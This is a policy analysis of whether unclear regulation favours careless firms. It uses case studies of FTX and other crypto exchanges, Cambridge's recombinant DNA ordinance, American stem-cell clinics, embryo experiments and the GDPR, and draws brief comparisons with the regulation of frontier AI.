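Soon after FTX failed, Brian Armstrong, Coinbase's chief executive, wrote that many American users and 95% of trading activity had gone offshore because the SEC had not created clear rules, and that punishing American companies for this made no sense. Jesse Powell, a co-founder of Kraken, said that regulators had refused to provide a workable way to offer these services under supervision, then went after "convenient, on-shore good actors". Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming called FTX and Binance the clearest example yet of why exchanges needed rules.

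The reasoning behind these statements is plausible. As in the entry model described earlier, the firms least worried about the law would go ahead. Americans who wanted tokens or derivatives that domestic exchanges were afraid to offer could turn to bolder foreign exchanges.

Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow at Duke, collected these statements to rebut them in Duke University's *The Crypto Industry Wants America to Become the Bahamas* (2026). He calls the SEC's position remarkably clear. Its chairmen during Trump's first term and under Biden repeatedly said that most tokens were securities, and the agency won most of its court cases. He argues that the companies understood this, but that complying would have forced them to change a profitable business full of conflicts of interest. They could instead fight in court, as Coinbase and Kraken did, or move somewhere more permissive.

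According to Reiners, FTX chose the Bahamas because the country had clear rules written for crypto. "FTX did not flee uncertainty", he writes. The company wanted a lighter regime with easy access to its regulator, and the licence made it look respectable. On this view, when the industry asks for "clarity", it really wants leniency. Bankman-Fried lobbied for a 2022 Senate bill that would have given the CFTC, a much smaller agency than the SEC, more power over crypto trading.

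Reiners is persuasive about FTX, and the timing supports him. According to Kramer Levin's *Third Circuit Chides SEC for Terse Refusal to Engage in Crypto Rulemaking*, Judge Bibas noted that the SEC's crackdown followed the crypto crash of mid-2022 and the failure of FTX. The crackdown therefore cannot explain why FTX chose the Bahamas in 2021. FTX also fits poorly with the view that careless companies benefit from unclear law, because it was extremely careless and still sought a country with clear rules.

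Reiners is less persuasive about the law in general. An exchange that lists hundreds of tokens has to know which ones are securities, and being told that most are does not help much with any particular one. A company could also accept that the law applied and still not see how to register under rules written for stockbrokers. The SEC now agrees with the industry that the law was unclear. Fintech and Digital Assets' *SEC Clarifies the Application of the Securities Laws to Cryptoassets* (2026) quotes its chairman, Paul Atkins, referring to "more than a decade of uncertainty". But Atkins used to advise the industry, and Reiners was writing to defeat a bill the industry wanted, so neither is a neutral judge of how clear the law was.

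### What FTX's Japanese customers got back

FTX also owned a Japanese exchange, FTX Japan, which it bought in 2022 to enter the market. Japan had strict rules, tightened after hackers stole customers' tokens from two Tokyo exchanges, Mt. Gox and Coincheck. An exchange had to put customers' cash in trust, keep their tokens separate from its own, and hold at least 95% of those tokens offline.

FTX Japan's customers began withdrawing their assets, including bitcoin, in February 2023, about three months after the bankruptcy. Customers of the main exchange waited until February 2025 for the first payments under the bankruptcy plan, which valued their tokens at November 2022 prices. Someone who had kept one bitcoin on the main exchange had a claim of about $17,000 plus interest, when a bitcoin cost more than $90,000.

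FTX Japan still had its customers' money when the rest of the group failed. A better safety culture at the top cannot explain why it fared better than FTX Digital Markets, because the two had the same owner. The existence of a rule cannot explain it either, since Bahamian law also required FTX to protect customers' assets, but Japan specified how the company had to do so. Both regimes were clear enough for FTX to get a licence, though Japan's was much stricter. FTX accepted the stricter rules to reach Japanese customers, which suggests that such rules do not always keep out a company that prefers lenient ones.

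### Where the trading and the developers are

Armstrong's 95% is weaker evidence than it sounds because it describes where trading took place at one moment, not how much had left the United States. Most of the world's traders were never American. Much of the trading was in derivatives, which Bankman-Fried put at more than two-thirds of all crypto trading. American law restricted who could offer derivatives and to whom, so some of that trading would have stayed abroad even if the rules had been perfectly clear. Some exchanges also inflate their volumes with fake trades. A better measure would be the share of Americans' trading that went offshore each year, but exchanges that officially banned Americans had good reason not to count them.

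Figures on software developers have similar problems. The venture capital firm Electric Capital estimated that the American share of crypto developers fell from 38% in 2015 to 19% in 2024. Unclear law may have driven developers away, but the share would also have fallen if the number of American developers grew more slowly than the number elsewhere. The period also begins two years before the SEC's report on The DAO. Most of these developers write open-source software and don't run exchanges, so their location is weak evidence of who holds customers' money or how carefully.

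### What changed after 2025

The second Trump administration reversed the SEC's policy. The SEC (2025) announced in February that it was dropping the Coinbase case while a new task force worked on clearer rules. By the end of May, it had also dropped its cases against Kraken and Binance. Trump pardoned Zhao in October.

The rules came later. In March 2026 the SEC and CFTC sorted tokens into five categories and said that several, including "digital commodities" and "digital collectibles", are not in themselves securities. Venable's *New Paradigm for Crypto Assets* (2026) warns that this interpretation may not bind the courts. In August the SEC proposed exempting some token offerings from registration, up to $75 million a year per issuer. WilmerHale's *A Step Towards Clarity* (2026) points out that the proposal does not cover how exchanges and other intermediaries should register, one of the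 main questions in the Coinbase dispute.

Congress has made less progress. In July 2025 it passed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins (tokens meant to keep a steady value, usually one dollar). The CLARITY Act, the bill that matters most to exchanges, would divide oversight of crypto between the two agencies and give the CFTC most of it. The House passed a version in 2025, but a motion to take it up in the Senate failed by 49 votes to 50 on 15 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026). Lummis accused the Democrats who opposed it of rejecting protections for customers' funds. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reported that opponents thought the bill far too lenient.

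The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Progress on the bill before then is possible but unlikely, according to a study by the exchange Bybit and DefiLlama Research described in *Democratic Senate can't thwart crypto rules but may slow regulatory process* (Bulusu, 2026). Exchanges therefore still depend on the attitude of whoever runs the SEC, which NPR notes can change with the administration.

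Some companies did come back. OKX opened an American exchange in April 2025, two months after pleading guilty to serving American customers without the required licence and agreeing to pay more than $500 million. Nexo, a crypto lender that had left in 2022 complaining of unclear regulation, announced its return the same month. This was almost a year before the SEC and CFTC published their interpretation. Both companies may have expected clearer rules to follow, but so far the SEC had only stopped suing. Because the government eased its policy before clarifying it, these returns are better evidence that strict enforcement had kept companies away than that uncertainty had.

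### The four questions

Exchanges were unsure about the law's scope (which tokens were securities and whether ordinary trading in them counted), its standard (how to register), and whether Congress would change it. But the worst conduct at FTX and Binance broke laws that were already clear, such as those against spending customers' money and ignoring sanctions.

FTX and Binance both moved their headquarters, but not from the United States. They gained customers worldwide, including some Americans, though both officially turned Americans away. Coinbase kept its main business in the United States and opened a new one offshore. If unclear American law helped FTX and Binance, it did so mainly by limiting what their American competitors could offer.

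FTX and Binance, the exchanges that gained, were less careful than Coinbase and Kraken, and the evidence for this does not depend on where they were based. FTX had no independent directors to oversee Bankman-Fried. Its co-founder Gary Wang testified that he gave Alameda special privileges in FTX's software in 2019, so the company was careless well before it moved to the Bahamas. Coinbase paid New York's financial regulator a $50 million penalty in 2023 for weak controls against money laundering, and the SEC accused Kraken of mixing customers' money with its own, which Kraken disputed. Neither lost its customers' assets. But four famous companies are not a fair sample, and firms that stayed in the United States could also behave badly. Celsius, a crypto lender based in New Jersey, collapsed in 2022, and its founder later received a 12-year sentence for fraud.

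FTX moved mostly because of strict rules, along with quarantine and taxes, rather than regulatory uncertainty. Uncertainty doesn't seem to explain Binance's conduct, since its compliance chief appears to have understood the obligations it avoided while serving Americans. The best example of uncertainty driving business abroad is probably Coinbase's exchange in Bermuda, although American limits on derivatives also played a part. Coinbase was one of the more careful companies, and it was asking the SEC for rules at the time.

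## Recombinant DNA research and stem-cell clinics

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms, often so that bacteria will copy a gene or produce its protein. When the technique appeared in the early 1970s, nobody knew how dangerous it was or who would regulate it, but scientists and officials wrote rules within a few years. American clinics that inject patients with stem cells operated under unclear law for well over a decade. If unclear law favours careless operators, the effect should be much stronger among the clinics than among recombinant DNA researchers.

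### From a voluntary pause to federal guidelines

In July 1974 a committee organised by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists to hold off on two kinds of experiment. As *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts, one kind gave bacteria resistance genes that their species lacked. The other joined genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the small loops of DNA that carry genes into bacteria. The letter also called for a meeting, which took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre in California. Most of the scientists there assumed the work would continue and debated the conditions for it.

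The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of biomedical research, issued guidelines based largely on those discussions in June 1976. According to Bernard Talbot, an NIH official, the guidelines assigned each type of experiment levels of physical and biological containment. Physical containment ranged from P1, the least restrictive, to P4. Biological containment meant using strains of bacteria or viruses that were unlikely to spread to people.

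The guidelines bound only laboratories that took NIH money, and Congress never passed a law to cover private work. Academic scientists therefore had a clear standard two years after Berg's letter, while privately funded companies had no federal rule to follow and could not predict what a town might demand of them.

### The Cambridge ordinance

In 1976 Harvard was planning a P3 laboratory for recombinant DNA research in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, who had been fighting the university for years, held hearings that summer. The city council then imposed a three-month moratorium on such research and appointed a board of residents, including clerical workers, physicians and a former mayor, to judge the danger.

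The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* reports that the board heard 75 hours of testimony and agreed unanimously that the research could go ahead under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's. The council adopted almost all of the board's recommendations in February 1977. The ordinance required all such research in the city to follow the NIH guidelines, whoever paid for the work. It also banned P4 experiments and created a city committee to oversee the universities' biosafety committees.

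Scientists in Cambridge thought the difference was substantial. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler 2025), a history of recombinant DNA rules around Boston, quotes the Nobel laureate David Baltimore, who complained to the provost of MIT that the city forbade experiments the NIH allowed. He wrote: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT or at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York until their own P3 laboratory was ready. The residents' board had deliberately not considered whether researchers might leave. *The Gene-Splicers Return* (McKibben 1980), an article in the Crimson, reports that many people had feared the city had scared researchers away.

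### Gilbert takes an experiment to England

One of them, the Harvard molecular biologist Walter Gilbert, did leave for a single experiment. He wanted to make bacteria produce human insulin, and work with human genes required much stricter containment. In the DNA Learning Center interview *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls flying to England in the late 1970s with "a laboratory in a kit" and driving it in a rented car to Porton Down, a British biological warfare laboratory.

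The Harvard Crimson's *Sorry, It Sort of Leaked* (1978) reported that Gilbert could do the experiment only in Britain, because the regulations there were less stringent. Scheffler adds that Gilbert feared the rules in Cambridge, Massachusetts, would delay him. Both explanations concern what the American rules required, and neither suggests that Gilbert was unsure what they meant.

The team had only one chance at the experiment, and it failed because contaminated equipment led them to isolate a gene that was not the human one. Harvard's biohazards officer then told researchers to clean their glassware in acid to remove traces of old DNA. The contamination reflected poor laboratory technique, but it endangered only the result. Porton Down existed to handle dangerous organisms, so Gilbert had not gone there for weaker containment. His trip is the closest parallel in this history to an offshore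 training run. A strict rule led him to move the experiment abroad, but the move did not make it obviously more dangerous.

### Why Biogen chose Cambridge

Gilbert also helped found Biogen, which grew out of a 1978 meeting of European and American scientists in Geneva. Biogen set up laboratories in several countries, partly to protect itself from unpredictable decisions by any one city or government. When it decided in January 1980 to open an American laboratory, one of its investors warned that Cambridge's biohazard committee would restrict the company's work and suggested other cities nearby.

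Biogen chose Cambridge anyway, and Scheffler found the reasons in the company's internal documents. Its American scientific advisers insisted on being close to Harvard or MIT. Its vice president for finance acknowledged that Cambridge's rules were stricter than those elsewhere in the United States. But he had found no suitable site in neighbouring Somerville, and officials in nearby Malden had raised concerns about the work. He wrote that the battle had already been fought in Cambridge, while "there is uncertainty in surrounding communities".

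The Cambridge rules were not in force when he wrote this, because the city had accidentally repealed them in 1978. Its biohazard committee had also lost so many members that it could barely function. MIT's *Beneath the biotech boom* (2025) describes how Biogen reminded the city to restore the rules. A company hoping to escape oversight would have had good reason not to mention the lapse.

After the reminder, the council decided that manufacturing with recombinant DNA was different from research and called back the residents' board to write new rules. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Hospitality, Cambridge Style* (1980), the rules could have been strict enough to force Biogen out of the city.

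In the negotiations that followed, Biogen accepted health monitoring, inspections and fees to pay for them. It also agreed to sterilise its waste before releasing it into the sewers, some of which were leaky wooden pipes more than 100 years old. Biogen accepted these burdens but wanted stable rules. It objected to the city reviewing its permit every year, because the city could use a review to close a plant that had cost millions of dollars. In April 1981 the council voted eight to one for a revised ordinance that replaced the annual permit review with an annual inspection, and Biogen went ahead with construction.

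### Did predictable rules attract biotechnology firms?

Biogen would probably have wanted to be near Harvard and MIT under almost any rules, so its choice of Cambridge alone is weak evidence that the ordinance attracted it. A better test is to compare Cambridge with towns just as close to the universities. Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne, tried two of them.

In late 1980 the company planned a laboratory in Somerville, which had no recombinant DNA rules because no universities there did such work. Ptashne said he would be willing to swallow anything the company made. About 200 residents who came to discuss the plan in early 1981 were not reassured. The city's aldermen would not issue a permit and seemed ready to consider a complete ban, so the company gave up on the site.

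Genetics Institute went next to Boston, which had no rules either. Residents of Mission Hill, a working-class neighbourhood already fighting a diesel power plant, organised against the laboratory, and the city passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's. The company opened in Boston but had no room there for manufacturing, and in 1982 it settled in Cambridge. In both places, the absence of a rule gave the company little freedom, because local politicians could write one after it arrived.

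By then Cambridge's politicians wanted the industry's taxes and jobs. Before a vote on the Genetics Institute site, Vellucci privately told the company's chief executive that he would "roast" him in public but wanted the company to come.

Lenders also cared about predictability. A laboratory could cost four times as much as office space and was hard to convert to other uses, so a bank that financed one was relying on the city to still allow the work years later. Banks and landlords asked Cambridge's biohazard committee for proof that a company had gone through the approval process. By 2024, about ninety communities in the Boston area had passed recombinant DNA rules, and the industry's trade association promoted a model ordinance based on Cambridge's.

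California is the main evidence on the other side, because it shows that a biotechnology company could avoid rules and still succeed. Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly because it feared demands for regulation elsewhere, and Cetus put its recombinant DNA laboratories in Emeryville rather than nearby Berkeley for a similar reason. When Emeryville passed its own rules, Cetus stayed and hoped that nobody would enforce them. The *New York Times* reported in 1982 that California's industry had grown faster at first because its rules were looser than those in Massachusetts towns.

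The ordinance therefore seems to have influenced which town near Harvard and MIT a company chose, but not whether it wanted to be near them. The text of the ordinance may have mattered less than this suggests. When Biogen's vice president wrote that the battle had been fought, he may have meant mainly that opponents in Cambridge had already had their say.

It is much harder to tell whether the companies that avoided rules were less careful. Cetus hoped Emeryville would not enforce its rules, but that doesn't show that its laboratories were unsafe. Some companies asked MIT's biosafety committee to review their plans before seeking public approval. Biogen, which had chosen the stricter city, had an accident there in June 1982, when a technician poured five gallons of genetically engineered bacteria down a sink and the company's president had to take samples from sewer drains. The epidemics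 that people feared never happened, so there is no record of serious harm to use in comparing the companies.

### When a patient's own cells become a drug

The stem-cell clinics' legal dispute was over the meaning of an existing rule. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must approve a new drug before anyone sells it, and approval normally requires clinical trials showing that the drug is safe and effective. Under a system the agency finalised in 2001, a product made from human cells or tissues counts as a drug or a biologic (a medicine made from living material) unless it qualifies for lighter regulation.

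A cell or tissue product must pass several tests to face only the rules against spreading infection. The Congressional Research Service's *Ninth Circuit Rules on FDA Regulation of HCT/Ps* (2025) describes the two that matter most to clinics. The cells or tissue must be no more than "minimally manipulated", and the seller must intend them for "homologous use", meaning they do the same basic job in the patient as they did before removal. A surgeon who removes tissue and puts it back into the same patient during the same operation is exempt from FDA regulation altogether.

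A treatment sold by two California clinics illustrates the dispute. According to the Ninth Circuit's *USA v. California Stem Cell Treatment Ctr* (2024), the doctors removed fat by liposuction, spun it in a centrifuge and used enzymes for half an hour to dissolve the structure holding its cells together. They then spun it again, washed it and filtered it to produce a concentrated mixture that included some stem cells. They injected this mixture into a knee, for example, to treat arthritis.

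Whether this is minimal manipulation depends on what the mixture is compared with. The FDA compares it with the fat taken from the patient, whose structure the enzymes have destroyed. The doctors compared it with the stem cells they wanted, which a trial judge found the process had not altered. The appeals judges accepted that the manipulation was minimal if the cells were the right comparison.

Homologous use leaves less room for argument, but still some. Fat cushions the body and stores energy, which are different functions from regrowing cartilage. A clinic could reply that a stem cell's basic function is repair, wherever it is. But that argument is hard to sustain for a clinic that advertises the same mixture for Alzheimer's disease, asthma and erectile dysfunction, as these clinics did.

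The exemption for surgery was more useful to clinics because it includes neither test. It covers anyone who removes cells or tissue and implants "such" cells or tissue in the same patient, and a clinic could say that it had both removed and implanted stem cells. Ropes & Gray's *Stem Cell Litigation Update* (2024) notes that a growing number of clinics relied on this exemption for treatments made from fat.

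### How many clinics, and when they opened

Leigh Turner, who studies the ethics and regulation of stem-cell treatments, and the biologist Paul Knoepfler made the first comprehensive count of American stem-cell clinics. They searched for businesses marketing stem-cell treatments and kept those that, as far as they could tell, had no FDA approval. Knoepfler (2016), in *New paper with Leigh Turner shows huge American stem cell clinic industry*, reported 351 such businesses with 570 clinics as of February 2016.

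Turner (2021), in *The American stem cell sell in 2021*, found 1,480 stem-cell businesses with 2,754 clinics at the end of March that year. He repeated his online searches over five years, added searches of Google Maps, and set up alerts for announcements of new businesses. He read the companies' websites to record what they sold and for which conditions.

Turner acknowledges that part of the fourfold increase reflects the better search. But many of the new entries came from announcements that a business had just opened or had added stem cells to its services, so much of the growth was probably real. Estimates varied widely, though. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Harms Linked to Unapproved Stem Cell Interventions* (2021), published two months after Turner finished counting, still gave the figure as "more than 700 clinics".

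Much of the growth came during a period when the FDA had promised to be lenient. In November 2017 it published guidance on how it interpreted minimal manipulation and homologous use. It also said it would generally not act against lower-risk products for three years, to give companies time to find out whether they needed approval and apply for it. It later extended this period to 31 May 2021.

Few companies used the time to seek approval, as the FDA had intended, and Citeline's *FDA Ups Pressure On Stem Cell Therapy Makers To Follow Product* reported that the agency was frustrated. Turner suggests that many businesses instead saw it as a good time to start selling. During these years, the FDA took two groups of clinics to court and sent 14 warning letters and 24 milder "untitled" letters, or about one formal letter for every 39 businesses on Turner's list. It also notified another 400 businesses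 that it had seen their advertising.

The grace period comes close to a natural test of uncertainty, because the FDA clarified its reading of the rules without relaxing them. If confusion about the rules had been the main problem, more companies should have applied for approval or stopped selling. But the FDA had also told companies that it was unlikely to punish them for several years. The boom that followed looks mostly like a response to weak enforcement, which businesses could predict quite well.

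The dispute about fat mattered to the 437 businesses that sold treatments made from patients' own fat, but it cannot explain the rest. Turner found 350 businesses selling cells from umbilical cords and 260 selling products from amniotic tissue. These come from other people's births, so a seller cannot claim to be returning a patient's own tissue during surgery. Another 220 businesses did not say what kind of cells they used.

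### The courts disagree, and then mostly agree

The FDA generally won in court until 2022. In 2014 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled that a patient's own stem cells, grown in a laboratory and mixed with an antibiotic, were a drug. In 2021 the appeals court covering Florida upheld an order against U.S. Stem Cell Clinic, whose treatment resembled the Californian one, and ruled that the surgical exemption "unambiguously does not apply".

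In August 2022 the California trial judge ruled the other way. Citeline's *US FDA’s Stem Cell Clinic Enforcement Takes A Hit* reported his finding that the mixture was not a drug. He held that the doctors were practising medicine, not manufacturing pharmaceuticals, and that their same-day treatment also fell within the surgical exemption.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, reversed him in September 2024. All three judges agreed that the mixture was a drug and that the exemption did not cover it, but they disagreed about how clear the exemption was. Two found both sides' readings of its words plausible and decided for the FDA after looking at the purpose and structure of the rules. The third, Michelle Friedland, thought the exemption was still ambiguous after considering purpose and structure, and that the court should defer to the agency's reasonable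 interpretation.

Courts had thus reached the same result while disagreeing about whether the text was clear, which suggests that the clinics' doubts had some basis. But the conflict between courts came too late to explain the boom, because Turner made his count in March 2021, before the FDA had lost any of these cases. Gonzalez (2024), in *Ninth Circuit Upholds FDA's Authority to Regulate Stem Cell Clinic Treatments*, calls the ruling against the agency a notable outlier.

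### What has changed since 2024

On 14 October 2025, the Supreme Court declined to hear the California clinics' appeal, according to SCOTUSblog's *California Stem Cell Treatment Center, Inc. v. United States*. *FDA secures major win as SCOTUS lets stem cell clinic ruling stand* (2025), a post on Knoepfler's blog The Niche, estimates that perhaps 300 firms had been selling injections made from fat.

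Several states reopened the question just as the federal courts were settling it. A Florida law that took effect in July 2025 lets doctors offer some unapproved stem-cell treatments for orthopaedic conditions, wounds and pain. Holland & Knight (2025) considers it in direct conflict with federal law. The law also requires these doctors to state in their advertising that the FDA has not approved the treatment, which gives the FDA evidence of a federal violation.

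In early 2026, Wyoming considered a narrower bill, limited to patients' own cells. Its sponsor, a veterinarian, argued that "a cell from your body is not a drug used in your body" (Sonntag, 2026, *Wyoming Lawmakers Move To Bypass FDA On Stem Cell Treatments*). The Ninth Circuit had rejected much the same argument less than 18 months earlier. According to *‘Right to Try’ Laws Place Stem Cells Front and Center* (2026), the bill became law in March and made Wyoming the fourth state with such a law.

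Federal policy could also change. Before taking office, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. said he would end what he called the FDA's war on stem cells. In February 2025, the agency held a workshop where industry representatives proposed lighter requirements for lower-risk products. So far the FDA has kept sending warnings. FDA's *R3 Medical Companies* (2026), a letter sent in August to a business in Arizona, lists unapproved umbilical cord products and serious manufacturing violations.

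Sonntag reports Turner's estimate that thousands of illegal clinics still operate and that federal officials have done little to stop their growth. Nobody has published a new count on the scale of Turner's since the Ninth Circuit's ruling. But if thousands of clinics remain after the FDA has won in three appeals courts, a clearer explanation of the law probably wouldn't make their owners close them.

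### Did careful developers stay in trials?

Some developers of stem-cell treatments did take the slow route of seeking FDA approval. The Ninth Circuit gave the example of Zynteglo, an approved treatment that uses the patient's own stem cells to treat an inherited blood disorder. Turner describes encouraging early trials in orthopaedics and cautious optimism about stem cells for Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, but as reasons for more research, not for selling treatments.

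The clinics seem to have been much less careful, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on whether they had approval. In 2017, FDA inspectors found that the two California clinics broke manufacturing rules and did not properly document patients' bad reactions. The doctors described their work as "patient-funded investigational research" and charged $8,900 for a typical treatment. Pew linked unapproved treatments to life-threatening infections, chronic pain and deaths. But the FDA tends to inspect businesses it already suspects, so its findings may not be typical. Trials and clinics were also not completely separate, since Turner's list included three units of academic medical centres.

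Careless businesses came to dominate the sale of stem-cell treatments, but they did not displace the developers running trials. Companies seeking approval wanted a product that doctors everywhere could prescribe and insurers would cover, while clinics charged patients directly. The trials probably lost some patients to the clinics, as Turner points out, and this matters most for rare diseases, where few people can take part. But he also notes that the clinics contributed little to research.

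### Two embryo experiments

One notorious experiment on human embryos avoided a strict approval rule, and another exploited a gap in enforcement. In 2015 John Zhang, a fertility doctor in New York, helped a Jordanian couple whose children had died of a disease passed on through the mother's mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. His team moved the chromosomes from the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria, fertilised that egg and, in Mexico, transferred the embryo to the mother's womb. She gave birth to a boy in April 2016.

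The FDA had insisted since 2001 that doctors needed its permission to try such techniques on patients. Congress effectively banned them in December 2015, after the transfer in Mexico, by forbidding the FDA to consider applications for trials that would alter an embryo's heritable DNA. The strict permission requirement therefore seems to have pushed the work out of the United States before there was a ban, and Zhang said he chose Mexico because it had no rules on the technique. Britain legalised mitochondrial replacement in 2015 under a strict licensing system, and doctors in Newcastle working under it announced eight births ten years later.

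He Jiankui stayed in his own country, China, to edit the embryos of twin girls, whose birth he announced in November 2018. He was trying to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines from 2003 forbade this but carried no clear criminal penalty. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, which suggests he knew he needed one. A court sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice, and China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. He took advantage of a gap in enforcement, much as the stem-cell clinics did, and had little reason to be confused about what the guidelines said.

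### The four questions and the comparison with AI

| Question | Recombinant DNA companies | Stem-cell clinics |
|---|---|---|
| What was unclear? | Future law: what a town might demand once a company arrived | Scope: whether a patient's processed cells were a drug. Enforcement was weak, but fairly predictable |
| Who moved, and who gained? | Gilbert briefly went to England. Biogen and Genetics Institute settled in Cambridge, which gained an industry | Most did not need to move. Businesses willing to sell without approval gained patients |
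| Were they less careful? | No good evidence | Probably, though inspections concentrate on suspects |
| Uncertainty or strictness? | Strictness sent Gilbert abroad and Californian firms to lenient towns. Uncertainty drove Genetics Institute out of Somerville | Mostly the high cost of trials combined with weak enforcement |

The clinics come closer than any crypto exchange to what people fear will happen with AI, but they were able to multiply because starting one was cheap. Equipment for isolating cells from fat cost about $30,000, and podiatrists, chiropractors and spas could add injections to their existing services. Training a frontier model costs many thousands of times as much. Only a handful of companies can do it, so a government can watch them more easily than the FDA could oversee more than a thousand small clinics. The clinics are a better guide to what might happen among small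 firms that build products on cheap AI models.

Cambridge is an imperfect guide for a different reason. Its ordinance applied only to work done within the city, so a company could have avoided it by renting a laboratory ten minutes away and still sold its medicines to anyone. An AI developer cannot so easily avoid a market-access rule such as the EU's AI Act by moving. Cambridge's experience may be more relevant to the data centres where developers train their models, which also depend on local permits and long-term loans.

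The people at risk from an accident in Cambridge lived near the laboratory and could question the company at a public hearing. A frontier model's failure could harm people anywhere, most of whom have no say in where it is trained. Recombinant DNA also became less frightening as scientists gained experience with it, which made it easier for the city to promise companies stable rules. A regulator that made the same promise for frontier AI would be committing to rules for models whose abilities it could not yet test.

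## Who lost and who gained under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on 25 May 2018. It is a market-access rule that covers foreign firms if they offer goods or services to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. Because it changed the rules for a huge number of businesses on a single day, economists could measure who left and who grew. Since 2023, data protection regulators have also used it against several frontier AI developers.

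### What firms did not know in 2018

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and gave firms two years to prepare, but several important points were still unclear when it took effect.

A firm needs one of six legal grounds to use personal data. One of them, "legitimate interest", lets a firm use people's data without asking them if it needs the data for a legitimate purpose and their rights do not outweigh that purpose. The firm has to make this judgment itself, and it may not find out for years whether a regulator agrees.

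Regulators told websites to rely on consent instead, but firms did not know how strictly regulators would judge it. Visitors had to opt in, and the notice had to list every outside company that would receive their data. *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) reports that most websites that asked for consent in 2018 in fact offered an opt-out, and that many loaded tracking cookies before the visitor had answered. Regulators criticised these practices in several reports but fined nobody in the industry for them until the end of 2020.

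Sending data to the United States was also risky. The EU's highest court struck down two successive transatlantic agreements on data transfers, in 2015 and 2020, in cases won by the Austrian lawyer Max Schrems. Each time, thousands of companies lost the legal basis they had relied on.

The GDPR set a clear maximum fine of €20 million or 4% of a firm's worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher. The fine for a typical violation was much harder to predict, and European regulators did not agree on common guidelines for calculating fines until 2023.

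### Ireland and the one-stop shop

Each EU country has its own data protection regulator. Under the "one-stop shop" system, the regulator in the country where a firm has its main European establishment leads any cross-border case. For Google, Meta, TikTok and X, that country is Ireland. Critics have long accused such companies of choosing Ireland because its regulator was lenient.

The timing doesn't fit this accusation well. Google set up its European headquarters in Dublin in 2003 and Facebook followed in 2008, and Ireland's low corporate tax is enough to explain both decisions. But companies did care which regulator they had. In January 2019, France fined Google €50 million for unclear privacy information and invalid consent to personalised advertising. France could act alone because Google's Irish office did not yet make the relevant decisions about users' data. That same month, Google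 made its Irish subsidiary responsible for Europeans' data.

Other regulators did find Ireland too lenient. When Ireland proposed to fine WhatsApp no more than €50 million for failing to tell users enough about how it used their data, they overruled it, and the final fine was €225 million (Euronews, *Ireland fines WhatsApp €225m for breaking EU data protection rules*, 2021). Irish fines have since become large and frequent. The latest, in September 2026, was €403 million against Google. However, The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026) reports that companies have paid barely €20 million of the roughly €4.5 billion that Ireland has imposed. A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay it.

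A company with a slow regulator may be certain about what the law requires and also reasonably expect no penalty for years if it doesn't comply.

### Apps that left Google Play

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store every quarter from July 2016 to October 2019. About 100,000 apps normally disappeared each quarter, but around 600,000 disappeared in the quarter when the GDPR took effect. About a third of all apps disappeared in the three quarters around that date. The number of new apps fell by 47%.

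These figures compare the store before and after the law, because Janßen and colleagues could find no group of apps that the law had not affected. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42% of apps by EU developers disappeared, compared with between 38% and 50% for developers in six distant countries, including India and Japan. This could mean that the law affected developers everywhere, or that something else was removing apps. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) argued that, without a control group, the paper probably overestimates how many apps left because of the GDPR. Janßen and colleagues say that Google's own purges of intrusive apps, the obvious alternative explanation, came either well before the law or well after it. New apps also became much scarcer in Apple's store.

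The apps that left accounted for about 3% of usage, and their developers had seldom updated them. Among apps that asked for at least one sensitive permission, such as access to a user's location or contacts, 30% left within a quarter, compared with 16% of those that asked for none. If asking for less data is a sign of care, the GDPR removed less careful apps faster, which is the opposite of what we would expect if unclear rules favored less careful developers. It is only a rough sign, though, because some apps, such as maps, need sensitive data to work.

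The study cannot separate the effect of uncertainty from that of compliance costs, but Janßen and colleagues also surveyed 650 German developers. Asked what made compliance hard, 85% named administrative burdens, 48% additional costs and 36% a lack of knowledge about the law's details. One developer who had withdrawn several small apps blamed an "uncertain as well as non-transparent legal situation". Overall, the work and expense of complying seem to have mattered more than uncertainty. The 36% may also overstate how unclear the law was, because some of those developers may not have studied it.

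### Websites and their suppliers

Most websites rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos. A visitor's browser contacts these vendors as the page loads, so researchers can see which ones a site uses. Johnson and colleagues scanned 27,303 popular websites 14 times between May and December 2018, using a connection that made them look like visitors from France.

Within a week of the law taking effect, the average site had cut its number of vendors by 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Sites were more likely to keep the big vendors, and the standard index of market concentration, which is the sum of the squares of vendors' market shares, rose by 17%. Google's share of the links between sites and vendors grew from 28.8% to 31.9%, and Facebook's from 3.4% to 3.6%. Without these two companies, concentration would have fallen. Sites that had used both Google's advertising platform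 and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 99% of the time.

Concentration rose about as much on sites without a consent tool as on sites with one, so users' consent choices don't seem to be the reason. Economists had predicted that consent rules would favour large firms because people would more readily agree to share data with a company they knew. But the websites themselves chose the large vendors, which Johnson and colleagues suggest may have offered a better product or a safer way to comply.

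It is hard to tell how much of this was due to uncertainty. Sites with only a few European visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were nearly all European, probably because fines depend on worldwide revenue. A site with few European visitors was risking as much money for much less business. That would be a reaction to the size of the penalty, although the site also had to guess how likely a penalty was.

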